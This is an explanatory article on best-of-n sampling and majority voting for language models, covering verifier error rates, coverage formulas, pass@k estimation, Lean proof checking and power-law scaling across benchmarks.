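# Best-of-n sampling and majority voting: when drawing more answers makes the final answer more reliable

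## What are best-of-n sampling and majority voting?

Best-of-n sampling and majority voting are two ways to get one final answer from a language model by asking it the same question several times, where n is the number of answers. In best-of-n sampling, an evaluator, such as a set of software tests or a second model trained to grade answers, picks one of the n answers. Majority voting uses no evaluator and takes the most common answer. Either method takes roughly n times the computation of a single answer, plus any computation needed for evaluation. People use these methods because the final answer is often, though not always, more reliable than one from a single attempt.

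Researchers classify both methods as test-time scaling, which means using extra computation when a model answers rather than during training. The preprint *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three forms. In the first, the model reasons for longer along a single line. In the second, a program searches over partial answers. In the third, the model writes n complete answers and a rule, such as best-of-n or majority voting, reduces them to one.

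### Why one question gets many answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different token early on can change the rest of the answer, so one answer might set up an equation while another tries small cases and makes an arithmetic mistake.

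A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The model gives each token a raw score, and the token's probability is proportional to e^(score/T). Since e^(score/T) is e^score raised to the power 1/T, changing the temperature from 1 to T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, three candidate tokens might have probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at T = 1. At T = 0.5, squaring and rescaling gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At T = 2, the probabilities become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so the least likely token is drawn nearly twice as often as at T = 1. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* gives 0.7 as the default in most applications.

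OpenAI's help page *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs. the API?* tells users to expect different answers whenever the temperature is above 0, and to set it to 0 for repeatable ones. Answers can still vary at 0 because, according to the engineering blog zansara, the setting fixes only the rule for choosing a token, and the scores the rule uses can shift slightly between runs.

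The success rate, p, is the probability that a single sampled answer to a given question is correct. It varies widely between questions that look alike. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three short programming problems on which Codex, an early model, had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 (about one attempt in 200).

p depends on the model, the wording of the prompt and the temperature, as well as on the question. Chen and colleagues found that a small version of Codex did best at a temperature of 0.2 when it had one attempt per problem, and at 0.8 when it had 100. With many attempts, the extra variety from a higher temperature makes up for some loss of accuracy on each attempt.

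Most of the mathematics also needs the n answers to be independent given the question, meaning that once the question is fixed, knowing the outcome of one sample doesn't change the probabilities for another. Suppose half the questions in an exam have p = 0.9 and the other half p = 0.1. Someone picks a question at random, without knowing which kind it is, and draws two answers. Each answer is correct with probability 0.5, but both are correct with probability (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41, compared with 0.25 if the answers were independent without fixing the question. After a correct first answer, the second is correct with probability 0.41/0.5 = 0.82, because the first answer is evidence that the question is an easy one. For someone who already knew the question was easy, the second answer's probability of being correct would be 0.9 both before and after seeing the first.

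The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) makes the same point about human voters, whose judgments correlate through shared evidence even if they never speak to each other. For a language model, independence holds almost by construction if every draw starts afresh from the same prompt, but not if the model can see its earlier attempts. Even independent draws can all lean towards the same wrong answer.

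### Letting a verifier choose

A verifier judges a candidate answer without being given the correct answer. It can be a program that checks formal proofs, a test suite, another language model acting as a judge, or a reward model (a model trained to score answers). The term "best-of-n" covers two ways of using a verifier.

Under pass/fail selection, the verifier accepts or rejects each candidate on its own, and the system returns an accepted one. The system can stop drawing candidates at the first acceptance. If the verifier accepts none, the system returns nothing or falls back on another rule. Under top-score selection, the verifier scores every candidate, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This rule always produces an answer, even when all n candidates are wrong.

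The literature has no settled names for these two rules. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) calls accepting or rejecting answers "verification" and picking the best one "ranking", but acknowledges that rankers are often called verifiers too. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the first rule rejection sampling and the second best-of-N. It also shows how one verifier can serve both rules, with rejection sampling accepting every answer that scores at or above a chosen threshold. Hariri and colleagues describe a hybrid that discards the candidates that fail a check and then ranks the rest by score.

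Verifiers make two kinds of mistake. To count them, suppose a model writes 100 answers to one question and 20 are correct, so p = 0.2.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Verifier rejects | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The true acceptance rate, t, is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer, here 18/20 = 0.9. The false acceptance rate, f, is the probability that it accepts a wrong one, here 8/80 = 0.1. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 18/26, or about 0.69. Although the verifier is wrong on only one in ten answers of either kind, almost a third of the answers it accepts are wrong, because wrong answers outnumber correct ones four to one among the answers it checks.

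Coverage is the probability that at least one of the n answers is correct, whether or not it is the one returned. Papers write it as pass@n, or as pass@k, where k is the number of samples. With a perfect verifier, the probability that the final answer is correct equals coverage, which is given by a short formula in p and n. With an imperfect verifier, the final answer is correct less often than that. Chen and colleagues drew 100 programs per problem from a further-trained version of Codex, and for 77.5% of the problems at least one program passed the tests. When they chose one of the 100 without using the tests, by taking the program with the highest average log-probability per token under the model, they solved 44.5%. A single draw solved 37.7%.

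### Letting the answers vote

Voting doesn't need a verifier. Suppose ten draws on an arithmetic question give the final answer 36 four times, 42 three times, 30 twice and 48 once. A strict majority vote returns the answer that more than half of the draws gave, and here there is none. A plurality vote returns the most common answer, which is 36. If a question has only two possible answers and n is odd, the two rules always agree.

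Papers on language models usually use "majority voting" to mean plurality voting. The usage goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which gives a formula that picks the most frequent final answer but calls this a majority vote. The paper calls the whole procedure, in which one model supplies all the votes, self-consistency.

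Majority voting requires answers that a program can compare. Software has to extract the final answer from each response and put it into a standard form, so that "1/2" and "0.5" count as the same vote. Wang and colleagues therefore limit the method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and note that open-ended text would need some measure of whether two responses agree. Two working programs for the same task are rarely identical, so coders tend to use tests instead. Majority voting also requires a rule for ties. With two draws, the votes either agree or cancel out, which is why *OMIBench* (2026), a preprint with a benchmark of olympiad-level questions about sets of images, skips from one sample to three.

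Majority voting estimates the mode of the model's distribution over final answers, which is the answer the model is most likely to give. A vote over a small sample may pick a different answer, but this almost never happens with a large sample unless the two most likely answers are nearly tied.

### Origins

In a 1785 essay, the French mathematician and philosopher Marquis de Condorcet argued that a majority of independent voters, each more likely to be right than wrong, is more reliable than any one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his theorem was largely forgotten after his death, until Duncan Black rediscovered his work in 1958. Grofman seems to have coined the name "Condorcet Jury Theorem" in 1975.

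Repeated sampling from language models developed within about nine months. In July 2021 Chen and colleagues, at OpenAI, scored Codex by pass@k, a measure they credit to Kulal and colleagues (2019). Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. That October Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, also at OpenAI, published *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They had a model write 100 solutions to each of several thousand school mathematics problems, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. On new problems they drew 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one. They also tried taking a majority vote among the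 highest-scored solutions, and found that with 100 samples it was best to count only the top three to five.

In March 2022, Wang and colleagues at Google tried a method without a verifier. They drew 40 solutions per problem from a model called PaLM and chose the most common final answer. Accuracy on the same kind of school problems was 74.4%, compared with 56.5% for a single answer written by always taking the most likely next token. All of these percentages come from models released well before 2025, so they aren't evidence of how current models perform.

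### Current uses

Drawing several responses to a hard question has become a standard way to improve performance, according to *Two Sample Sizes in Test-Time LLM Ensembling* (2026), an October preprint. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026), a preprint from the same month, stresses that voting in principle works with any reasoning model and needs no extra training. On *OMIBench*, scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of votes, up to the experiment's maximum of 16.

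Researchers are still working on verifiers too. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026), also a preprint, trains a verifier to choose among 64 solutions to difficult mathematics problems and reports accuracy up to 6% better than with earlier verifiers. It identifies the two bottlenecks of the approach as the difficulty of spotting the correct solution in a large pool and the time it takes to write so many.

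Companies use these methods too. Dorner and colleagues report that OpenAI has published majority-vote results, that Anthropic's Claude 4 used best-of-n in a "high compute" mode, and that DeepMind's AlphaCode filtered programs with test cases. In June 2025 OpenAI added a "Best-of-N" feature to its coding assistant Codex, by then a quite different product from the original Codex. Users "pick the best approach" themselves, according to the announcement quoted in the forum thread *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*. Vaughan (2026), in *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem*, wrote in July 2026 that the tool offered one to four attempts per task and that users still selected among them manually.

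Much repeated sampling is done to train models rather than to answer users. Developers have a model answer many questions many times, keep the answers that a verifier accepts, and train the next model on them. Dorner and colleagues describe this as a routine way to make synthetic training data, and Stroebl and colleagues warn that every wrong answer the verifier accepts becomes a mislabelled example. Where no verifier exists, developers can treat the majority answer as the correct one. *PRISM* (2026), a preprint, places such methods in a family of training methods that need no known answers and get their feedback from the repeated samples.

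Voting can also combine answers from several models. *Two Sample Sizes in Test-Time LLM Ensembling* studies weighted votes among models, which may favour different wrong answers to the same question. Models can also vote on whether a candidate answer is acceptable, with the most frequent verdict deciding. This panel of judges serves as a verifier, but its vote counts any bias the judges share several times.

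### One correct answer, or the most frequent one

In the earlier example, ten draws gave 36 four times, 42 three times, 30 twice and 48 once. If the correct answer is 48, a verifier that can recognise correct answers will select the one draw that gave it, whereas a majority vote will return 36. If the correct answer is 36, the vote returns it without a verifier, even though six of the ten draws were wrong, because the wrong draws were split among three other answers. Wang and colleagues based their method on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on a final answer more than mistaken ones do.

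Best-of-n sampling works when at least one of the n answers is correct and the verifier selects it, while majority voting works when the correct answer is the most frequent. Drawing more answers never lowers the chance that at least one is correct. In a vote, more draws bring the vote shares closer to the model's own probabilities for each answer, so they help on questions where the model's most likely answer is correct and hurt where it is wrong.

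## How fast does success grow with n when the verifier is never wrong?

When a verifier accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one, best-of-n sampling fails only if all n answers are wrong. The probability of success is then 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the success rate of a single draw. Each extra sample raises this probability by less than the one before. The number of samples needed depends heavily on p. For a 99% chance of success, a question with p = 0.6 needs 6 samples and a question with p = 0.01 needs 459.

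### Deriving the formula

For one question, with the model, prompt and temperature fixed, every draw has the same success rate p and is wrong with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent given the question, all n are wrong with probability (1 − p)^n. Coverage is the probability that at least one draw is correct, so it equals 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the verifier always accepts a correct answer and never accepts a wrong one, success equals coverage, and so

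success = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.1 and n = 5, for example, all five draws are wrong with probability 0.9^5 = 0.59, and success is 0.41.

The formula applies to one question at a time. Using a benchmark's average success rate as p gives a result that is too high, for reasons the next section explains.

Assuming a fixed p is fairly harmless. If someone varies the prompt between draws, the success rate may differ from draw to draw, but the probability that every draw fails is never higher than if each had the average success rate. With two draws at success rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37, compared with 0.36 for two draws at 0.2.

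Independence between draws matters much more. If the temperature is 0 and the model writes the same text every time, success stays at p no matter how large n is.

Few fields have a verifier that is never wrong. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026), a preprint that uses the same formula as its baseline, lists code with a test suite, proofs with a proof checker and numerical answers with an answer key. But a wrong program can pass a finite test suite, and an answer key exists only where somebody already knows the answer, so proof checkers are the best real example.

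### What the formula implies

The n-th sample changes the outcome only if the first n − 1 are all wrong and the n-th is correct, so it raises the probability of success by p(1 − p)^(n−1). At p = 0.1, the first sample adds 10 percentage points, the second 9, the tenth 3.9 and the forty-fourth about 0.1.

To find how many samples bring the failure probability down to some target d, set (1 − p)^n = d and take logarithms:

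n = ln d / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| | p = 0.6 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with 1 sample | 60% | 10% | 1% |
| Success with 5 samples | 98.98% | 40.95% | 4.90% |
| Success with 10 samples | 99.99% | 65.13% | 9.56% |
| Success with 100 samples | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 63.40% |
| Samples for 90% success | 3 | 22 | 230 |
| Samples for 99% success | 6 | 44 | 459 |
| Samples for 99.9% success | 8 | 66 | 688 |
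| Mean draws if one stops at the first success | 1.7 | 10 | 100 |

Raising the chance of success from 90% to 99% takes about as many additional samples as reaching 90% did, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.9%. For the three programming problems on which the original Codex had per-sample success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, the formula gives 2, 25 and 919 samples to reach a 99% chance of success.

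When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and the formula simplifies to

success ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

In this approximation, only the product np matters. A hundred draws at p = 0.01 and a thousand at p = 0.001 both succeed about 63% of the time. While np is well below 1, the success rate is close to np, so doubling the samples almost doubles it, as the table shows for 5 and 10 samples at p = 0.01. The curve then flattens, so reaching 50% takes about 0.7/p samples and reaching 99% takes about 4.6/p. The approximation is always slightly too low when p is small, and it is too inaccurate to use at p = 0.6, where it gives 45% for a single sample instead of 60%.

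A system that checks each answer as it arrives can stop at the first correct one. Let M be the mean number of draws this takes. The system always makes one draw, and with probability 1 − p that answer is wrong and it needs another M draws on average, so M = 1 + (1 − p)M, which gives M = 1/p. Dorner and colleagues get the same value as a special case of a formula for imperfect verifiers.

The mean is a poor guide to how many draws to allow, because a system that stops after 1/p draws still fails about 37% of the time when p is small. A higher limit adds fewer draws on average than it might seem, since most runs stop early. With a limit of n, the i-th draw takes place only if the first i − 1 were all wrong, which has probability (1 − p)^(i − 1). Adding up these probabilities for all n draws gives a mean of (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p. At p = 0.1, a limit of 44 gives 99% success with an average of 9.9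 draws. This saving depends on making the draws one after another, so the user may wait longer than if the model had written all 44 answers in parallel.

### Verifiers that err only by rejecting

Suppose the verifier never accepts a wrong answer but sometimes rejects a correct one. In the notation of the previous section, its false acceptance rate f is 0 and its true acceptance rate t is below 1. A draw now produces an accepted answer only if the answer is correct, with probability p, and the verifier accepts it, with probability t. The two together have probability tp. The rest of the derivation goes through as before, with tp in place of p:

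success = 1 − (1 − tp)^n.

If p = 0.1 and the verifier rejects half of all correct answers, tp is 0.05. Reaching 99% success then takes 90 samples instead of 44, and the mean number of draws to the first accepted answer is 20 instead of 10. Drawing more samples fully makes up for the correct answers that the verifier rejects. Every answer the system returns is still correct, and if it runs out of samples it returns nothing, so the user knows it has failed. Once f is above 0, the system can return a wrong answer without the user knowing, and a later section covers that case.

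Drawing more samples makes up for the verifier's rejection of correct answers only if t is above 0 for that question. For example, a verifier with a strict time limit might accept short proofs and reject long ones. If 30% of the correct proofs a model writes for a theorem are short, t is 0.3 and about three times as many samples are enough to compensate. If all the model's correct proofs of that theorem are long, t is 0 and more samples won't help.

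Checkers sometimes reject answers for reasons unrelated to correctness. *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science* (2025) allowed each model 16 attempts per theorem, and re-ran any attempt that timed out, ran out of memory or lost its connection, without counting it toward the 16. This keeps such failures from lowering the measured success rate, but in a system with a fixed budget they would still use some of it.

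### Estimating coverage from logged samples

Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers estimate coverage from a log. Suppose a model has written m answers to one question and c of them are correct. The standard estimate of coverage for n samples, where n is at most m, is

1 − C(m − c, n) / C(m, n),

where C(m, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from m. The fraction is the share of all sets of n logged answers that contain only wrong ones. Chen and colleagues proposed this estimator in their paper on Codex, writing n for the size of the log and k for the number of samples.

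The estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true coverage. Any n positions in the log hold n independent draws, so at least one of them is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose each choice of n positions scores 1 if it includes a correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. Each score then has expected value 1 − (1 − p)^n. The estimator is the average of these scores over all C(m, n) choices. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, even when the choices overlap, so the estimator's expected value is also 1 − (1 − p)^n. Chen and colleagues reach the same result by algebra, summing over the binomial distribution of c.

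Using c/m, the share of correct answers in the log, as p in the formula underestimates coverage on average. In the smallest example, p = 0.5, m = 2 and n = 2, so the true coverage is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75.

| Correct answers in the log (c) | Probability | Unbiased estimate | Estimate from using c/m as p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.625 |

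Using c/m is equivalent to drawing n answers from the log with replacement. The same answer can be drawn twice, and the repeat adds no chance of success, so the estimate is too low on average. The bias shrinks slowly as the log gets longer, and Chen and colleagues found that some of it remained even when the log was more than five times as long as n. They used logs of 200 programs per problem to estimate coverage for up to 100 samples. If one program in such a log is correct, the unbiased estimate for 100 samples is 0.5, while the estimate using c/m is 0.39.

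The unbiased estimator is right on average but can be far off for a single question. If p is 0.005, true coverage with 100 samples is 0.39. But a log of 200 samples has no correct answer 37% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0, and exactly one correct answer another 37% of the time, which gives 0.5. Averaging over many questions reduces this error. Drawing just n answers and noting whether any is correct would also be unbiased, but the estimates would vary even more because each could only be 0 or 1.

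The log also has to contain at least n answers to give an unbiased estimate of coverage for n samples. Coverage is a polynomial in p of degree n, but the expected value of anything computed from m right-or-wrong outcomes is a polynomial of degree at most m. A log of 200 answers therefore can't give an unbiased estimate of coverage for 1,000 samples, and anyone who extends the curve that far has to assume something about p.

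The proof requires the logged answers to be independent draws for the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a preprint, warns against treating the test cases run on one program as separate attempts. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) violates the requirement more mildly, because its method, PlanSearch, produces many related programs in a single run. The estimator still gives the fraction of n-program sets from that run that contain a correct program, but it may be a biased estimate of coverage. The paper acknowledges this and says the bias is probably small.

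A similar count estimates accuracy when a fallible verifier picks the top-scoring answer. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) ranks the m logged answers to each problem from highest to lowest score. The answer ranked i-th has the top score in C(m − i, n − 1) of the C(m, n) possible sets of n answers. Adding these counts for the correct answers and dividing by C(m, n) gives the estimate. The paper used m = 128 to estimate accuracy at n = 64. If the verifier ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, the result equals the coverage estimate.

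### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and their proofs as code. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if it follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. People can mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", which Lean treats as an unproved assumption.

In the preprint *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine Lean with repeated sampling almost exactly as the formula describes. Their 32-billion-parameter model writes each proof without seeing its earlier attempts, and Lean checks every proof. They count an attempt as correct only if it compiles without errors or gaps and repeats the target statement word for word. The second condition prevents the model from getting credit for proving an easier statement.

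On the 244 high-school competition problems in the MiniF2F test set, the model solved 89.8% within 32 attempts, 92.6% within 1,024 and 93.0% within 2,048. On PutnamBench, which has 672 university-competition problems, it solved 48 within 32 attempts, 59 within 64, 88 within 1,024 and 93 within 2,048. These curves flatten much earlier than the formula predicts for any single p, because p differs between problems.

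Leang and colleagues also compare fresh attempts with self-correction, in which a model revises a failed proof. Goedel-Prover-V2, another open model, solved 57 PutnamBench problems within 32 attempts by revising its proofs, while their own model solved 48 without revision. With a larger budget, their model solved 88 problems in 1,024 fresh attempts, using slightly less estimated computation than Goedel-Prover-V2 used to solve 86. Leang and colleagues suggest that revisions often keep an early mistake, which fresh attempts avoid. The formula also assumes fresh attempts. Since the two models were trained differently, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of starting afresh.

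None of these figures is the upper limit for AI provers. Leang and colleagues note that the closed system Seed-Prover solved 331 of the PutnamBench problems using an unclear amount of computation. Recent general-purpose models can also use Lean while they work. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) is a collection of Lean statements that Google DeepMind maintains. On 100 of its problems, most of them already solved, Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% in a single attempt without Lean and 68% when it could run Lean and respond to the errors.

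### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

The Lean Language Reference section *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Lean checks only the first. For proofs that may be deliberately misleading, among which the section counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs, it recommends a tool called comparator. Someone writes the statement in a trusted file, and comparator rebuilds the proof in an isolated environment, runs it through the kernel and checks that it proves that statement. The user still relies on Lean's logic, the kernel's code, comparator, the isolation and the correctness of the statement in the trusted file.

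Weaker checks have let bad proofs through. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that could make a proof appear to succeed even though the kernel had not checked it in the ordinary way. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Leang and colleagues tested their model with Lean 4.9.0-rc1, which predates the fix, but that is not evidence that any of their proofs used the bug.

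Wrong statements are a more common problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants. Their software flagged 4,833 possible faults, counting duplicates across variants, and could prove 398 of them, for instance by finding a counterexample to the theorem. Some faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. One benchmark problem had a trivial proof because its assumptions contradicted each other, and anything follows from a contradiction.

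An audit reported in *Formal Conjectures* found that 14 of those 100 statements didn't match the intended mathematics. Seven differed slightly but were at least as hard as the original, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. An unprovable statement has p = 0, so the success rate stays at zero however many proofs the model writes. A weakened statement is worse for the user, because Lean can accept a proof that doesn't settle the intended question. Drawing more samples can't reveal the mistake, since Lean checks all of them against the same statement.

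Sometimes the intended meaning of a problem is in doubt. In January 2026, the AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the problem's wording on the website that collects his problems was vague at the time, and it was at first unclear whether the proof addressed the version Erdős meant.

Models don't reliably catch these errors either. The preprint *AI4SLT* (2026), about formalising statistical learning theory in Lean, describes three wrong statements that survived several rounds of review by an AI agent. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a human constructed counterexamples. It recommends that a human review every statement before proof attempts begin, and that repeated failure prompt a second look at the statement. If p were 0.01, the formula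 gives only about a 1% chance of 459 failures in a row, so a run that long is evidence that p is lower.

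## Why does the formula overstate success over many questions?

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n gives the coverage for a single question. Benchmark results usually give one average success rate for all the questions, and using that average as p overestimates coverage whenever the questions differ in difficulty. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from 2024, gets 27% of its attempts right on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. With p = 0.27, the formula gives 96% coverage at 10 samples, but the measured coverage is 61%.

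### Why the average gives an upper bound

If one question has p = 0 and another has p = 0.5, the average is 0.25, and the formula gives 94% for ten draws. But the model never solves the first question, however many answers it draws. It almost always solves the second within ten draws, and usually within the first few, so coverage over the two questions is 50%.

The same thing happens with any mixture of success rates. Plotted against p, the failure probability (1 − p)^n drops steeply from 1 and then levels off. This curve is convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points lies above it. For two questions, the true failure rate is the midpoint of the line between their points. Putting the average p into the formula gives the point on the curve directly below, so the formula understates the failure rate. This is Jensen's inequality, and it holds for any number of questions.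 The two rates are equal only if n = 1 or every question has the same p. Bay and Yearick add that spreading the success rates further apart without changing their average can only widen the gap.

Coverage also can't fall below the average success rate, because (1 − p)^n is never more than 1 − p. It stays at that rate for every n if each question has p = 0 or p = 1. With an average success rate of 27%, coverage at ten samples can therefore be anywhere from 27% to 96%, depending on how difficulty varies across questions.

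### A worked case

For *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 answers to each of 128 MATH problems and released the logs. Iyengar (2026) calculated the 61% figure from each problem's own success rate in a preprint, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. If p were 0 for those 44 and equal for the other 84, it would be 0.41 for each of the 84, and coverage at ten samples would be 65%. The hardest third of the problems thus accounts for most of the shortfall.

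A less crude description uses the Beta distribution, a family of distributions between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β and mean α/(α + β). If success rates follow it, the correlation between two attempts at the same randomly chosen question is 1/(α + β + 1). For these logs Bay and Yearick report a mean of 0.27 and a correlation of 0.48, so α + β = 1/0.48 − 1 = 1.083, which gives α = 0.29 and β = 0.79. Because both parameters are below 1, the questions' success rates cluster near 0 and near 1.

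Coverage then follows from a product. Every failed draw is evidence that the question is a hard one. Under a Beta distribution, the average success rate on questions that have resisted i draws is α/(α + β + i), so the next draw also fails with probability (β + i)/(α + β + i). For ten draws, i runs from 0 to 9:

0.730 × 0.860 × 0.905 × 0.928 × 0.942 × 0.952 × 0.959 × 0.964 × 0.968 × 0.971 = 0.41.

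The Beta model therefore predicts 59% coverage, close to the measured 61%. The formula with an average p uses a 0.73 chance of failure for all ten draws, ignoring that a question is probably harder if earlier draws failed on it. In the Beta model, a tenth draw solves only 2.9% of the questions on which the first nine failed.

| Samples per problem | Formula with p = 0.27 | Beta, α = 0.29, β = 0.79 | Measured |
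|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 10 | 96% | 59% | 61% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 79% | 82.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 94% | 98.4% |

The Beta model is less accurate at large n. At 10,000 samples it predicts that 5.5% of problems remain unsolved, but the language model failed on only 1.6%, or two of the 128. Coverage at 10,000 samples depends almost entirely on how many questions have p = 0.001 rather than p = 0.0001, and that number has very little effect on the mean and the correlation, which set the Beta model's two parameters.

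### From exponential curves to a power law

On any one question, each further draw multiplies the failure probability by the same factor, 1 − p, so it falls exponentially with n. The average failure rate over a benchmark often falls much more slowly, as a power of n.

Suppose that for small x, the share of questions with p below x is proportional to x^b, for some positive b. After n draws, the model has almost certainly solved a question with p well above 1/n and probably hasn't solved one with p well below 1/n. The unsolved questions are therefore roughly those with p below 1/n, and their share is proportional to (1/n)^b, or n^(−b).

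The exact calculation adds only a constant. Let the density of success rates near zero be C·p^(b−1). For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), so the average failure rate for large n is approximately

∫ C·p^(b−1)·e^(−np) dp = C·Γ(b)·n^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The substitution x = np takes the factor n^(−b) outside the integral, and the integral that remains is the definition of Γ(b). If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the failure rate is exactly 1/(n + 1). At ten draws that is 9%, compared with 0.1% from the formula with the average p of 0.5.

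For a Beta distribution, the exponent b is α. When α = 0.29, halving the failure rate takes about 11 times as many samples, however many the model has already drawn, whereas on a single question it takes a fixed number of additional samples.

Brown and colleagues found this slow growth when they tested several families of models, all released before 2025. They fitted the curve log(coverage) ≈ a·n^b, with a and b both negative. When coverage is close to 1, −log(coverage) nearly equals the failure rate, so the failure rate approximately follows a power law. The curve fit most models and tasks, but it fit Llama-3-8B-Instruct poorly on formal proofs.

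The formula greatly overstates the success of their weakest models. Pythia-160M got 0.27% of its attempts at MATH problems right and solved 57% of the problems within 10,000 samples, where the formula gives practically 100%. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Gemma-2B got 0.02% of its attempts right and solved 7.1% of the problems within 10,000 samples, where the formula gives about 86%.

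Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They confirmed that the failure rate on each MATH problem falls exponentially with n, and found the same in logs of jailbreaking, which here means repeated attempts to get a model to comply with a harmful request. They then proved that a power-law density near p = 0 produces a power law in n and, under mild conditions, is the only kind of density that does.

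Repeated jailbreaking of Llama 3 8B is an exception that fits the theory well. Its success rate improved faster than any power law because every prompt in the test worked within the sampling budget, so there were no extremely hard prompts to slow the average improvement.

A power law also can't last forever on a real benchmark, because the benchmark has a finite number of questions. Once n is far above 1/p for the hardest solvable question, the failure rate on solvable questions falls exponentially. The power law describes a middle range, which in these experiments covered several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the spread of difficulty that produces a power law may be common because people design benchmarks with a mix of easy and hard questions, and because researchers pay more attention to results with a neat pattern.

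### Forecasting coverage from a small sample

Drawing 10,000 answers per question takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to predict coverage from fewer. The simplest method plots coverage against n on logarithmic axes and extends a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) lists several faults in this method. The points all come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated. The fit also gives every point equal weight, even though some are much noisier than others. Most seriously, the straight line assumes a power law, which may appear only at large n. If the failure rate is the sum of a large term that shrinks quickly and a small term that shrinks slowly, a line fitted at small n mostly reflects the first term, while the second makes up most of the failure rate at large n.

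Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution to the number of successes on each question and compute coverage from it. They also spend more of the sampling budget on the questions that look hardest, because at large n coverage is almost the same whether a question has p = 0.25 or p = 0.75. With 10,000 samples in total, they predicted the coverage measured with 10,000 samples per question much more accurately than earlier methods did.

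Iyengar's results are less favourable to the Beta distribution. On MATH and CodeContests, forecasts for up to 8,192 samples per question, made from 32 samples per question, were off by an average of 3.3 percentage points with the Beta distribution and 2.6 with a fitted power law.

All such forecasts rest on an assumption about the hardest questions. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, a preprint by Singh and Singh (2026), shows that a fixed number of samples per question determines coverage only up to that number of draws, except in special cases, even with unlimited questions. For example, Singh and Singh construct a finite set of success rates that produces exactly the same distribution of success counts in 64 draws as success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. Beyond 64 draws, the failure rates diverge. After n draws, the failure rate is 1/(n + 1) for the evenly spread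 success rates, while for the finite set it eventually falls exponentially with n.

Coverage at one number of draws only loosely constrains coverage at a larger number. If a fraction q of questions remain unsolved after n draws, Jensen's inequality puts the fraction still unsolved after a larger number k between q^(k/n) and q. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, q is 39% at ten draws. From that alone, the fraction unsolved after 100 draws could be anywhere from 0.008% to 39%. The measured value is 17%.

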